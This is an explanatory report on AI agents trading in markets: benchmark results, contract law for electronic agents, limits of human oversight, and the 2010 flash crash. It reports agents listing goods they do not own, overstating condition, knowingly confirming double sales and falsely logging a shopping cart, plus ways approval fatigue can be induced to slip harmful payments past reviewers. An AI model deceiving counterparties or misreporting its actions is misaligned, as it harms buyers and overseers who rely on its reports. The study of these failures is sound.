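In *BazaarBench*, published in October 2026, Wang, Shi and colleagues tested agents in a simulated marketplace for second-hand goods. They built three base markets, each with 100 agents running on a single model, and let them trade for 30 simulated days. The goods and prices came from a public sample of eBay listings. They then copied each market's final state, switched 20 of the agents to one of five tested models, and ran the market for seven more days.

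In each continuation, those 20 agents had one of three sets of instructions. The ordinary instructions set buying and selling goals and required honesty. The deadline version added targets, such as completing three sales within five days. The adversarial version told agents to get money out of others, for example by listing goods they didn't own, but kept the honesty rules, so the agents had conflicting orders.

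The researchers looked for six kinds of safety failure. The table totals the attempts that all five tested models made in the three markets.

| Failure | Example | Ordinary | Deadline | Adversarial |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overstated condition | Listing a "good" phone as "like new" | 9 | 6 | 1,056 |
| Item not owned | Listing a phone the seller doesn't have | 34 | 31 | 233 |
| Double promise | Promising one phone to two buyers | 71 | 107 | 116 |
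| Premature closing | Confirming a deal before the delivery date | 188 | 202 | 284 |
| Privacy or off-platform dealing | Sharing an address or asking for payment elsewhere | 1,011 | 884 | 2,056 |
| False reputation claim | Claiming 200 five-star reviews that don't exist | 26 | 40 | 37 |

The privacy count is partly the result of a strict test. In more than a third of the attempts under ordinary instructions, an agent sent a photo without choosing a privacy setting, and the setting didn't change the photo.

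Wang and colleagues also measured how often a tested seller's deal went through although the item was unavailable or in worse condition than listed. They report these rates as shares of all deals the seller had committed to.

| Tested model | Ordinary | Deadline | Adversarial |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.1% | 10.6% | 16.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 13.9% | 11.7% | 55.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 15.2% | 17.4% | 16.3% |
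| GPT-OSS-120B | 17.5% | 14.3% | 31.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 19.7% | 15.8% | 41.4% |
| All five | 15.4% | 13.8% | 33.4% |

Under ordinary instructions, most faulty deals came from poor record-keeping. In 126 of the 141, the seller had already sold the item in another deal. One seller promised its only tablet to a buyer for $27, then offered it to a second buyer as a backup, and the second buyer accepted. The seller wrote in its notes that this was "a potential double sale situation which is problematic", but it confirmed both sales anyway.

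Deadlines increased the number of deals by about a third and attempted double promises by about half, with an increase for every model. The share of faulty deals didn't rise, so the deadlines seem to have added errors roughly in line with the extra trade.

Under adversarial instructions, GPT-5.4 made 746 attempts to list goods that it didn't own or whose condition it overstated, while the slightly newer GPT-5.5 made five. A principal who wants to cheat can therefore do much more damage with some models than with others, and a counterparty usually can't tell which model it is dealing with.

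Cheating raised earnings only because buyers couldn't check the goods. An agent could inspect an item before confirming, but the simulator returned the quality recorded with the listing, which nearly always matched the seller's claim. Average weekly earnings per tested agent rose from $20.19 under ordinary instructions to $32.80 under adversarial ones. When the researchers recalculated, assuming that every buyer who inspected would have spotted the problem and refused, the averages were $17.65 and $18.18, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. An agent that pays for a file through x402 before seeing it also can't check what it is buying.

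These rates are not estimates of fraud in a live market. The researchers ran each combination of market, model and instructions only once, and the platform, unlike an ordinary online shop, didn't reserve an item when a seller accepted an offer. Reserving items would probably prevent most double sales on one platform, but a seller's agent that bargains on several platforms at once would still need its own record of what it has promised.

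### Making agents keep their promises

An agent can also break a promise on purpose. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, July 2026) compared ways to prevent this among 18 agents running on DeepSeek-V3. Each agent could make one of three goods. It lost one point for each unit it made and gained three for each unit of the other two goods it consumed, so an agent that made two units and swapped them for one of each other good ended the round four points ahead. An agent could also defect by taking its partner's goods and delivering nothing. Ng and Shen instructed the agents to maximise their own total and to feel no obligation to cooperate.

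In every condition the agents could send messages, privately or to everyone, and seven of the eight conditions also had a formal mechanism. To increase the strain, the researchers added programs that always defected, until these made up 16 of the 34 traders in the last 50 rounds. The scores are the average total points per honest agent over 200 rounds.

| Condition | What it adds to messages | Score |
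| --- | --- | --- |
| Mediation | A neutral party that can carry out the swap | 1,556 |
| Network rewiring | The right to cut off cheats and find new partners | 1,352 |
| Governance | An automatic regulator that warns, fines and suspends | 1,288 |
| Baseline | Nothing | 1,209 |
| Contracting | Signed contracts with a penalty for breach | 1,130 |
| Reputation | A public score based on past trades | 1,105 |
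| Judicial | Complaints, for a fee, that can lead to penalties | 852 |
| Costly sanctions | The right to pay to punish another agent | 685 |

Mediation worked because neither trader could defect once both had handed a swap to the mediator. It was free, and agents used it for 57.8% of trades. Contracts did worse than messages alone. The agents rejected 723 of the 4,817 contracts they drew up, let another 725 expire, and broke 21% of those that came due. They completed only 2,717 trades under contracting, compared with 12,563 in the baseline. Penalties failed in the sanctions condition because each agent preferred to let others pay to punish cheats.

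Ng and Shen next tried to break mediation with AI agents whose instructions they rewrote six times to make them more harmful. The most damaging version spread suspicion between honest partners by citing real trades and adding claims about motives that nobody could check. It also flooded agents with bait offers. Together, these tactics cut the honest agents' score by 13.3%. The first and crudest version raised the score by 14%, which Ng and Shen think happened because the attackers supplied extra trade. But each condition was run only once, so the increase could also be due to chance, and so could mediation's 15% lead over network rewiring.

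Even when nearly half the traders were cheats, the baseline's score fell by only 11% between the first 50 rounds and the last 50. The agents could remember who had cheated them, which would help less in a market where an agent can return under a new name.

The simulated mediator was honest, free, and able to deliver both sides' goods. The nearest equivalent in a real market is escrow, where a third party holds the payment until the buyer has the goods. An escrow service has to charge a fee and needs a reputation of its own. It can confirm that a Finnish file arrived, but assessing the quality of the Finnish takes judgement and time.

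### When a program's agreement binds its principal

If nothing in the software forces an agent to keep its side of a deal, the other side has to rely on the law. Nearly every US state has enacted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which was written with much simpler programs in mind. It covers "electronic agents", programs that act without a person's review. Under section 14, two such programs can form a contract even if no individual was aware of their actions or of the terms. The official commentary treats a program as a tool, and the person who uses a tool is generally responsible for the results.

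The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 adds that a court can't refuse to enforce a contract solely because an electronic agent helped form it, as long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". Neither act explains how to apply that phrase to a program that chooses its own terms.

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) has since drafted rules with AI in mind. It adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024 and later published it with a guide for legislators (UNCITRAL, 2025). The law covers machine-to-machine transactions (UN Information Service, 2024). In December 2024, the UN General Assembly passed a resolution without a vote recommending the law to all states (UN General Assembly, 2024). The model law has no legal force in a country until that country enacts it.

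Under Article 5, a contract isn't invalid merely because no person reviewed it. Under Article 7, the parties follow any procedure they have agreed on for deciding whose contract it is. Otherwise, an automated system's action counts as the action of the person who uses the system for that purpose, and an unexpected outcome alone doesn't release that person from the contract. The law applies whether or not the system behaves predictably, so a principal can't avoid a deal by arguing that nobody could have foreseen what a language model would do.

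Article 8, which countries can leave out, makes an exception for glaring errors. Suppose the translation agent offers the Finnish manual for 40 cents when its usual price is $40, and the tool maker's agent accepts at once. The tool maker can't rely on the offer if the translator couldn't reasonably have expected it and the tool maker knew, or should have known, that the translator didn't expect it. At 40 cents the translator has a good case. At $31 it almost certainly has none, and neither would the owner of the bicycle that went for $38, so principals still bear the cost of poor bargaining.

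It isn't obvious what a party "knew" about a trade when only its software was involved. Singapore's Court of Appeal faced this question in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). After a fault on a cryptocurrency exchange, B2C2's trading program sold at about 250 times the market price, and the exchange reversed the trades the next day. The court looked at what the programmer had known and intended, found no intention to exploit a mistake, and held the exchange liable for reversing the trades. That approach suits a program with fixed rules but is harder to apply to an AI agent whose principal wrote only "get a good price".

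Businesses that trade regularly can settle some of this in advance. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) is a draft of standard terms for the European Law Institute, which hasn't yet approved them. The institute adopted model rules on digital assistants for consumer contracts in 2025. Standard terms would help least on open networks, where two agents may meet only once.

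### Withdrawing authority during a negotiation

When a principal cancels an agent's authority because it is bargaining badly, the effect depends on what the agent has already sent. Suppose the tool maker's agent offers $40 for the translation at noon, the translator's agent accepts one second later, and an employee of the tool maker cancels its agent's authority one second after that. There is already a contract, so the cancellation comes too late unless the parties agreed on a clearance period, a waiting time in which a principal can still cancel.

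If the translator's agent hasn't yet answered, the tool maker can normally still withdraw the offer, but under ordinary contract law the withdrawal has to reach the other side before the acceptance. Switching off the tool maker's agent doesn't send a withdrawal, so the offer stays open, and an acceptance a second later probably creates a contract that the tool maker doesn't want.

The hardest case is an agent that keeps dealing after its authority has ended, perhaps because the cancellation hasn't reached every server on which it runs. With human agents, the law protects outsiders who reasonably believe the authority continues. A supplier can usually enforce an order from a purchasing clerk whom the company dismissed that morning, if nobody told the supplier. Courts may well extend that reasoning to software, but the Model Law doesn't address withdrawn authority. The tool maker could argue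 that it was no longer "using" the system when the agent made the deal, and the translator could answer that it had no way to know the authority had ended.

In current markets, a seller often has no way to know how much a buyer's agent may spend or when its authority ends, since none of the required fields on an A2A agent card state either. A2A lets a buyer cancel a task, but this can stop the work without settling whether the buyer owes money for it. Once an agent has signed an x402 payment, nobody can hold it back. When a deal closes in two seconds, cancelling an agent's authority will usually stop its next purchase but not the one that caused the alarm.

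## When trading runs faster than supervision

The damage from a faulty agent depends largely on how many purchases it completes before somebody stops it. The halt delay is the time a supervisor needs to detect a fault, decide to stop the agent and put the stop into effect. The intervention window is the time between the first faulty transaction and the point after which nobody can prevent or undo serious harm. Supervision can prevent that harm only if the halt delay is shorter than the intervention window. When the halt delay is longer, the market runs at machine speed relative to that supervisor.

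Suppose a faulty update makes the tool maker's agent order the same $40 translation once a minute, and the company considers a $2,000 loss serious. The window is 50 minutes. An alert reaches an employee after 20 minutes. She spends ten more working out what is wrong and five finding and disabling the agent's payment key. The halt delay is therefore 35 minutes, and the company loses $1,400. If the agent instead orders every ten seconds, the window shrinks to a little over eight minutes. With the same 35-minute delay, the agent places 210 orders and the company loses $8,400.

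Other choices change these times too. The window is longer for a card payment, which a bank may reverse, than for an x402 payment. The halt delay grows if the first attempt to stop the trading fails, and removing a bad seller from a registry would often fail to stop it. A few lines of code that refuse a second identical order within an hour have a halt delay of almost zero, so neither version of the faulty agent is fast relative to that code.

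Automated payments can still be slow enough for people to supervise. A standing order pays the rent every month without anyone's approval, but the tenant has weeks to notice a wrong amount. High volume becomes dangerous when a single fault affects a large share of the transactions, as it might if many agents ran on the same model or read the same wrong price. Card networks process thousands of payments a second, but a thief with one stolen card makes only a handful of them, and the bank can block that card without stopping the others.

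### How much a slow stop commits

If the rate and size of the payments stay steady, the money at stake is a simple product:

money committed before a halt = transactions per second × value of each × halt delay

If 1,000 agents each make one payment every ten seconds, together they make 100 payments a second. If a person needs ten minutes to halt them, they make 60,000 payments in that time. Those payments total $18,000 at $0.30 each, roughly the average x402 payment, or $18 million at $300 each.

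| Value of each payment | Halt delay of 5 seconds | Halt delay of 1 minute | Halt delay of 10 minutes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $0.30 | $150 | $1,800 | $18,000 |
| $300 | $150,000 | $1.8 million | $18 million |

Today's traffic is well below this. The x402 payments that Ling and colleagues counted on Base averaged about $1.82 a second, including wash trading. If every payment had been faulty, agents would have committed about $1,100 during a ten-minute halt delay, or somewhat more during a burst. That amount could grow quickly even if agents got no faster, because raising the average payment from $0.30 to $300 would increase it as much as making a thousand times as many payments.

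The formula estimates the money committed, which can be more than the money lost. Some of the 60,000 purchases may be good, and perhaps only a tenth of the agents have the fault. Budgets also cap the total. If each agent has $1,000 and can't refill its wallet, it stops after three payments of $300, about half a minute in, and the 1,000 agents commit $900,000 instead of $18 million. The formula understates the damage when prices rise during the fault, which can happen when agents base their prices on each other's.

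### The $23 million book about flies

In a feedback loop, each participant's action becomes the signal for the next action. In 2011, for example, two booksellers on Amazon used programs that reacted to each other. A postdoc in evolutionary biologist Michael Eisen's lab wanted to buy another copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print classic on how flies develop. Amazon listed 15 used copies from $35.54 and two new ones from $1,730,045.91 (Eisen, 2011, *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*).

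Eisen worked out the rule by repeatedly reloading the page. Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price to 0.9983 times that of a seller called bordeebook, presumably to be slightly cheaper than everyone else. Some hours later, bordeebook raised its own price to 1.270589 times profnath's. Eisen guessed that bordeebook didn't have the book and would have to buy a copy elsewhere if somebody ordered it, so it listed the book at a markup and relied on its better customer ratings to attract buyers.

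Each rule makes sense alone, but together they multiply the price by about 1.268 (0.9983 × 1.270589) each round. Any product above 1 makes the price climb without limit, and neither program had what Eisen calls a sanity check. Ten rounds applied to the first prices he saw give a figure within $50 of the peak, which was $23,698,655.93, plus $3.99 for shipping, on 18 April. The next day profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's soon fell to $134.97.

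The price takes about 52 rounds to rise from $100 to the peak. Judging from their later prices, the sellers may have started near $100, in which case the climb took more than seven weeks. After ten rounds the book costs about $1,080, which a collector might believe. After 20 it costs about $11,600, and after 30 about $125,000.

This market was fully automated, and apparently nobody supervised it for weeks, but it didn't run at machine speed. A seller who checked once a week would have found the price at most about five times too high. As far as Eisen reports, nobody bought the book at these prices, so it may never have been too late to prevent serious harm. Techdirt's *The Infinite Loop Of Algorithmic Pricing On Amazon* says the daily interval between price changes kept the loop from getting totally out of control.

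At one round a second, the same two rules would raise the book's price from $100 to more than $23 million in under a minute. A supervisor who needed ten minutes to halt trading would stop it after 600 rounds, when the price would have more than 60 digits. No one would pay that, so the danger is in the first dozen rounds, when the prices are still believable and a buyer's agent with a generous budget might accept one. A line of code capping the listing at $1,000 would have stopped the climb on the tenth round at either speed.

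### Seconds against microseconds

Agents that run on language models can trade too fast for people to supervise, even though they are about a million times slower than the programs at trading firms. Those programs react in microseconds, while an agent needs seconds to read a message and reply. A person who needs ten minutes to halt trading can't stop a fault that does its damage in two minutes, any more than one that takes a millisecond. The difference in speed therefore doesn't rule out a comparison with the 2010 flash crash, in which US share prices collapsed and rebounded within minutes.

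Many slow agents together can also trade as fast as one fast program. A thousand agents that each need ten seconds per payment spend money at the same rate as a single program that pays every hundredth of a second. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) argues that real-time human oversight will often be impossible because AI systems can make thousands of decisions in an instant. Agents built on language models can reach that speed only as a large group.

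Having many agents makes up for each one's slowness only if they can act without waiting for one another and have the same fault. A thousand purchasing agents that all read a corrupted price list meet both conditions. If each agent has a one-in-a-hundred chance of going wrong in its own way, about ten are faulty at once and the formula's $18,000 falls to $180. The agents also need enough sellers. When a thousand of them want the same translator, who can take 20 jobs a day, the other 980 have to wait or look elsewhere.

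Adding agents doesn't speed up a chain in which each step depends on the one before it. If two language-model agents replaced the booksellers' programs and each took five seconds to respond, a round would last ten seconds and 52 rounds would take 8 minutes and 40 seconds. A thousand more agents wouldn't shorten that if each had to see the latest price before setting its own. A supervisor with an alarm on price changes would have a fair chance of stopping this loop, but if halting trading took ten minutes, the price would peak first. A language model might also balk at a million-dollar textbook, unlike the 2011 programs, but buyers in Zhu and colleagues' experiment exceeded their budgets, which is a reason not to count on it.

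Large numbers of agents can also lengthen the halt delay. Suppose the thousand agents belong to a thousand different principals. In ten minutes, each agent makes 60 payments of $0.30, and the $18 total is unlikely to alarm anyone. Only someone with access to all the payments, such as a payment facilitator or an analyst watching the blockchain, can see that they add up to $18,000, and that person may have no authority over the agents.

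### Approving and watching

A supervisor can approve each action before it happens, or watch the agent work and step in when something looks wrong. Products often combine the two. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites, asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences. On sensitive sites such as email, its "watch mode" requires a person to actively supervise. It declines some high-risk tasks.

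An agent that needs approval waits for its supervisor, so a slow supervisor delays the principal, while an agent that is only watched keeps trading, so a slow supervisor costs the principal money at the rate the formula gives. Requiring approval in effect removes the halt delay, but it takes many reviewers. If a reviewer needs ten seconds per payment, a thousand agents that each pay every ten seconds need a thousand reviewers who do nothing else. At $20 an hour, each approval costs more than five cents, nearly a fifth of a $0.30 payment.

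People who use coding agents tend to move from approving actions to watching the agent work. Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code, its coding agent, let it run with automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and that the share rises with experience, according to The Decoder's *ai agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, according to The Greek Courier's repost of the study, *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026).

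This may be a sensible way to supervise a coding assistant, whose mistakes people can often correct afterwards, but it is poorly suited to payments. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that the top users let the agent work for more than 40 minutes at a stretch. An agent that paid every ten seconds would make 240 payments in 40 minutes.

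### How well people review agents' actions

Most of the evidence on human review comes from software development, where agents already act at high volume. Anthropic ran the largest experiment, which it describes in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In a test environment, 1,053 paid testers approved or refused an agent's commands. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

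Even fresh reviewers missed about five dangerous commands in six, so tiredness explains only part of the problem. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result, because the article announces an automated checker that replaces manual approval and blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose. People spending their own money would probably check more carefully, but they are unlikely to look closely at the four-hundredth payment of two cents.

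In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's requests for permission. Most of those requests are harmless, so the high rate alone doesn't show that people approve carelessly. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they do object when they have something substantial to judge, although some of those rejections are surely matters of taste. The contrast is a reason to put people in charge of budgets, lists of permitted sellers and purchasing plans, and to use other means to supervise single payments.

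Many people turn off approval requests when they are frequent. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with how agents handled users' files, and problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those cases the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In 31 the request was uninformative, for example because it showed a command without its effect on the files. A request to approve a $0.30 payment to a string of letters and digits is similarly uninformative.

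Developers of these systems know about this problem and call it approval fatigue. The *Singapore Consensus* notes that Perplexity and Anthropic regard it as a core vulnerability, and that researchers at Google DeepMind expect attackers to cause it on purpose. A dishonest seller could do this easily by sending a buyer's agent 50 harmless two-cent invoices before a harmful one.

#### Faults that look like success

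People miss errors even when they have only a few pieces of work to check. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six programming tasks each and a coding agent to do them with. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect, which passed the automatic checks but broke a written requirement. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions. They fixed 10 of 36 silent defects in the first round and, after seeing how their first solutions had done, 18 of 35 in the second. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five.

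Visible failures were much easier to spot than silent ones, and they briefly made people more careful. When a silent defect came straight after a task with a visible failure, participants caught it in 12 of 24 cases. When a correct task came in between, they caught it in 1 of 11. These numbers are small, and some tasks were much harder than others, but the difference remained after adjusting for task difficulty. If the pattern holds elsewhere, an alarm makes a supervisor more attentive for only a short time.

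Bad trades often resemble silent defects. The payment goes through and the Finnish translation arrives, but nothing in the record shows that the translation is wrong or that the agent paid twice the usual price. Participants who caught a silent defect in a program averaged 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 minutes for those who missed it. Checking a translation or a price may take less time than checking a program, but few people will spend even a minute checking a $0.30 purchase.

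Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, studied an agent that browses websites for its user. In one test, participants asked it to put a pizza in an online shopping cart, and one participant also wanted garlic puffs and fries. The agent logged that the cart held three items, and the participant believed it, but there were only two. An agent's own log is therefore a poor safeguard against its mistakes.

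The researchers then designed a better display, which set out the task's requirements and the assumptions the agent had made. Participants found errors faster with it, but their overall accuracy hardly improved, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. Each of the paper's three studies had only 12 participants. Even so, the results are a reason not to assume that a good dashboard will shorten the halt delay, because a supervisor who is wrongly confident won't decide to stop.

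Professionals also take shortcuts when supervising agents. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, some of whom treated passed tests as a guarantee that an agent's code was correct. A purchasing manager would take a similar shortcut by treating a completed payment and a delivered file as proof of a good deal.

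#### Matching the work to the reviewers

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that people also get worse at supervising the longer they do it. They build on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation that the more work a machine takes over, the less its operators practise the skills they need when it fails. A purchasing clerk who has not bargained for two years will be slower to see that $95 is a bad price. Mitchell and colleagues offer this as a position and draw much of their support from studies of other kinds of automation, so it is still uncertain how fast these skills fade in people who supervise agents.

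Reid and colleagues recommend that an organisation set a maximum load for each reviewer and measure how long requests wait, how long reviewers spend on them and how often reviewers refuse them. When requests exceed the limit, the system should slow down, pause less important agents or bring in more reviewers. They also suggest leaving some decisions to people to maintain human skills, and giving reviewers the authority to stop an agent or withdraw its access to tools.

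A reviewer who can carefully judge 200 requests a day would cover only two seconds of small-payment trading by the thousand agents above. Reid and colleagues would therefore let automatic rules handle actions that are low-risk and reversible, and send people the ones that are large, unusual or impossible to undo. A $0.30 x402 payment fits partly in both groups, because it is tiny but irreversible.

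Automatic checks also miss bad payments. Suppose that 1% of the thousand agents' payments are bad and that a checker catches 89% of these, the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's checker caught. It would still miss about 66 bad payments in ten minutes, worth about $20 at $0.30 each and nearly $20,000 at $300. Reid and colleagues propose that organisations test their human reviewers by slipping known errors into the stream of requests and counting how many the reviewers catch. Market operators could run the same test with fake invoices, and measure the halt delay by timing how long someone takes to stop an agent that pays them.

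## What happened in the flash crash and other automated failures

Financial exchanges have years of experience with programs that trade too fast for people to supervise. The flash crash of 6 May 2010 was largely over within about half an hour. On 1 August 2012, a faulty program at the brokerage Knight Capital ran for 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million. On 10 October 2025, crypto exchanges forcibly closed about $19 billion of their customers' positions within a day. These three failures had different mechanisms, and different people could have stopped them.

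All three took place on order books, which list the offers to buy and sell that an exchange has received but not yet matched. Suppose a book holds offers to buy 100 shares at $10.00, another 100 at $9.90 and another 100 at $9.00. Someone who sells 100 shares gets $10.00 each, but someone who sells 300 at once pushes the price down to $9.00. A market maker is a firm that keeps offers to both buy and sell in the book and earns the small gap between their prices. When market makers withdraw, fewer offers remain and the same sale moves the price further. High-frequency traders use programs that react within fractions of a second, and they seldom hold anything for long. Many act as market makers but have no duty to continue.

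A futures contract is an agreement to buy or sell something at a fixed price on a later date. The E-mini S&P 500 future, which trades on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), follows an index of 500 large US companies. One contract is worth $50 times the index, which came to about $55,000 in early May 2010. A fund that owns shares can sell E-minis to protect itself against a fall in the market without selling its shares.

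### 6 May 2010, minute by minute

The fullest official account of the flash crash is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by staff of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulate US futures and share markets. It appeared almost five months after the crash, and the commissions themselves took no position on its conclusions.

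Prices had been falling for most of the day because of worries about Greek government debt, and by the early afternoon the order books held fewer bids than usual. At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual-fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, as a hedge for its shares. The staff report didn't name the company, but the press identified it as Waddell & Reed. Each minute, the program aimed to sell contracts equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, "without regard to price or time".

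According to the staff, the same company had once taken more than five hours to sell as many contracts, using manual orders and programs that also considered price and time. CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, said the sale took about 20 minutes this time.

The 9% rule treated high volume as a sign that there were plenty of buyers. But volume also rises when traders pass the same contracts around. If ten firms buy the same contract one after another, a second apart, the volume is ten contracts, although only the last firm still holds it.

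High-frequency traders bought many of the first contracts and built up a net holding of about 3,300. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 of these to reduce their risk, competing with the program that had sold them the contracts. The E-mini fell by about 3% in those four minutes. Arbitrageurs, who profit when the same thing has different prices in two places, bought the cheap futures and sold equivalent amounts of shares and of SPY, a fund that tracks the index. SPY then fell by about 3% too.

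By 2:45:13 few buyers wanted to hold the contracts for longer than a moment. Over the next 14 seconds, high-frequency traders bought and sold more than 27,000 contracts, worth some $1.4 billion and making up about 49% of all trading, but added only about 200, worth about $11 million, to their holdings. Those trades also counted toward the volume that set the selling program's pace. The E-mini fell another 1.7% in about 15 seconds, and the bids left in its order book came to less than 1% of the morning's level.

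At 2:45:28 a CME safeguard called Stop Logic paused E-mini trading for five seconds. It acts when a chain of stop orders (instructions to sell once the price drops to a given level) would move the price too far at once. CME Group told Congress that trading reopened with a best bid of 1,056.50 and that the price reached 1,097 three minutes later, a rise of almost 4%.

#### From futures to single shares

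The pause covered only the futures, and many individual shares kept falling after the E-mini had started to recover. Trading firms' systems had stopped automatically when prices moved unusually far, so that staff could check the data. The staff had some reason to doubt it, since some New York Stock Exchange quotes were reaching the public feed late with timestamps that made them look current. Some firms resumed trading on a smaller scale, and others left the market.

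During the flash crash, firms that normally fill small investors' orders from their own holdings began sending those orders to the exchanges, where few genuine bids were left. The remaining quotes included stub quotes, which are placeholder bids and offers at absurd prices such as one cent or $100,000. Market makers posted them to satisfy their duty to quote prices and never expected anyone to trade at them. An investor who had asked to sell at the best available price could therefore receive a penny a share. Accenture shares traded at one cent, and Sotheby's at almost $100,000.

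The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, lost about 600 points in the five minutes before 2:47 p.m. At its lowest it was down 998.5 points on the day, or about 9%. By 3:00 most shares were trading at sensible prices again.

That evening the exchanges and FINRA, the brokerage industry's own regulator, cancelled more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities, all at prices at least 60% away from the price at 2:40 p.m. If a share had stood at $50, they cancelled a sale at $20 but not one at $21. A trader who had bought at $18 and resold at $45 lost the purchase but still had to deliver on the sale, leaving him owing shares he didn't have. A firm that expects this treatment has a reason to stop bidding when the market most needs bids. CME Group afterwards called for uniform standards, set in advance, for cancelling mistaken trades.

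### Who or what caused the flash crash

Procter & Gamble shares plunged only after the E-mini had fallen sharply, which rules out an early rumour that a trader caused the crash by mistyping an order for those shares.

The staff report blamed the combination of a very large seller that ignored price, a market that was already nervous and short of bids, and high-frequency traders that first absorbed the contracts and then added to the selling. CME Group disputed the seller's role the day after the report came out. The seller's 75,000 contracts were 1.3% of the 5.7 million that traded that day and less than 9% of the volume while its program ran. The program made less than 5% of all sales in the steepest three and a half minutes of the decline, and more than half of its own sales while the market was rising. CME Group also argued that the order's size couldn't have scared other traders, because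 they didn't know it.

CME Group had an interest in how the crash was explained because the sale took place on its exchange, and its statement drew attention to the fragmented share markets. The 1.3% figure is also weaker evidence than it seems, because volume counts a contract every time it changes hands, while a hedger needs buyers who will keep the contracts. High-frequency traders did nearly half the trading in the last seconds but kept almost none of the contracts. The 5% figure doesn't rule out the program as a cause either. A program that follows the previous minute's volume falls behind when volume is rising fast, so its share of sales would drop even while it was selling more contracts each minute.

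The point about timing is harder to answer. The staff's own figures support it, since they put the program's sales at about 35,000 contracts before the pause, which leaves some 40,000 for the recovery. The program followed the same rule throughout but sold more while the market was rising than while it was falling, so its selling can't be the whole explanation. The selling did its damage when the order book was nearly empty, and buyers absorbed it easily once they had returned.

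#### What the fast traders did

*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues, 2011) uses the exchange's audit trail, which records who made each trade, to study the role of high-frequency traders in the E-mini market. It concludes that these traders didn't trigger the crash, but that their responses to the unusually heavy selling made it worse.

Later versions of the paper described the traders' role differently. In 2014, Kirilenko and colleagues wrote that the fast traders had contributed by "demanding immediacy ahead of other market participants". To demand immediacy is to trade at once against an existing offer instead of posting one and waiting. Suppose 100 contracts are on sale at 1,100.00 and more at 1,100.25. A fast trader who sees buyers taking the cheaper ones can buy the last ten, and a slower buyer then has to pay 1,100.25. The extra cost is $12.50 a contract, but every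 slower trader may have to pay it.

The version of Kirilenko and colleagues' paper that the *Journal of Finance* accepted compared 6 May with the three days before it and found that the most active high-frequency traders did not change their trading pattern when prices fell. This is compatible with the earlier conclusions. Firms that hold a few thousand contracts and resell them quickly provide a useful service on a normal day, but they can't absorb 75,000 contracts from one seller, and their reselling adds to the pressure if nobody else is buying. If this is right, someone watching the E-mini market for high-frequency traders that had begun to behave strangely would not have found any.

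#### The spoofing case

In April 2015, almost five years after the crash, US prosecutors brought 22 criminal charges against Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London. He had modified commercial trading software to place large orders to sell E-minis and cancel them before anyone could accept, a practice called spoofing. The orders make it look as if heavy selling is coming, other traders lower their prices, and the spoofer profits from the fall. On the day of the crash, Sarao's orders amounted to about $200 million in bets on a falling market, and he replaced or modified them 19,000 times before cancelling them. The CFTC held him "at least significantly responsible for the order imbalances" in the futures market. He pleaded guilty to wire fraud and spoofing in 2016.

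His orders came to only about a twentieth of the value of the mutual-fund company's sale. Unlike that sale, they were meant to be seen, so they may have frightened off buyers out of proportion to their size. According to the charges, though, he ran the program for more than two hours and switched it off at about 2:40, shortly before the steepest part of the fall. He could have helped thin the order book, but it is hard to see how he drove the final collapse.

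The case also shows how long it can take to find a manipulator, even in a market with complete records and a single operator. Two weeks after the crash, CME Group's executive chairman testified to the Senate that its staff had examined the main participants in a period with more than 3 million system messages and had found no evidence of improper or illegal activity (Duffy, 2010).

In *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) read the staff report as showing that there was "no one culprit", which still seems the best reading. The large sale is the most plausible trigger, but the order book was already thin, and the fall in prices spread because firms in several markets reacted to one another's trades.

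### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Few dispute what caused the losses at Knight Capital, a US broker that handled around a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order that Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings, traces the failure to software that the firm had stopped using nine years earlier.

Knight's order router filled a customer's order, called the parent, by sending smaller child orders to the exchanges. An old feature of the router, Power Peg, had a counter that added up the shares bought and stopped the child orders once the parent was filled. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to another part of the program and never tested whether Power Peg still worked without it.

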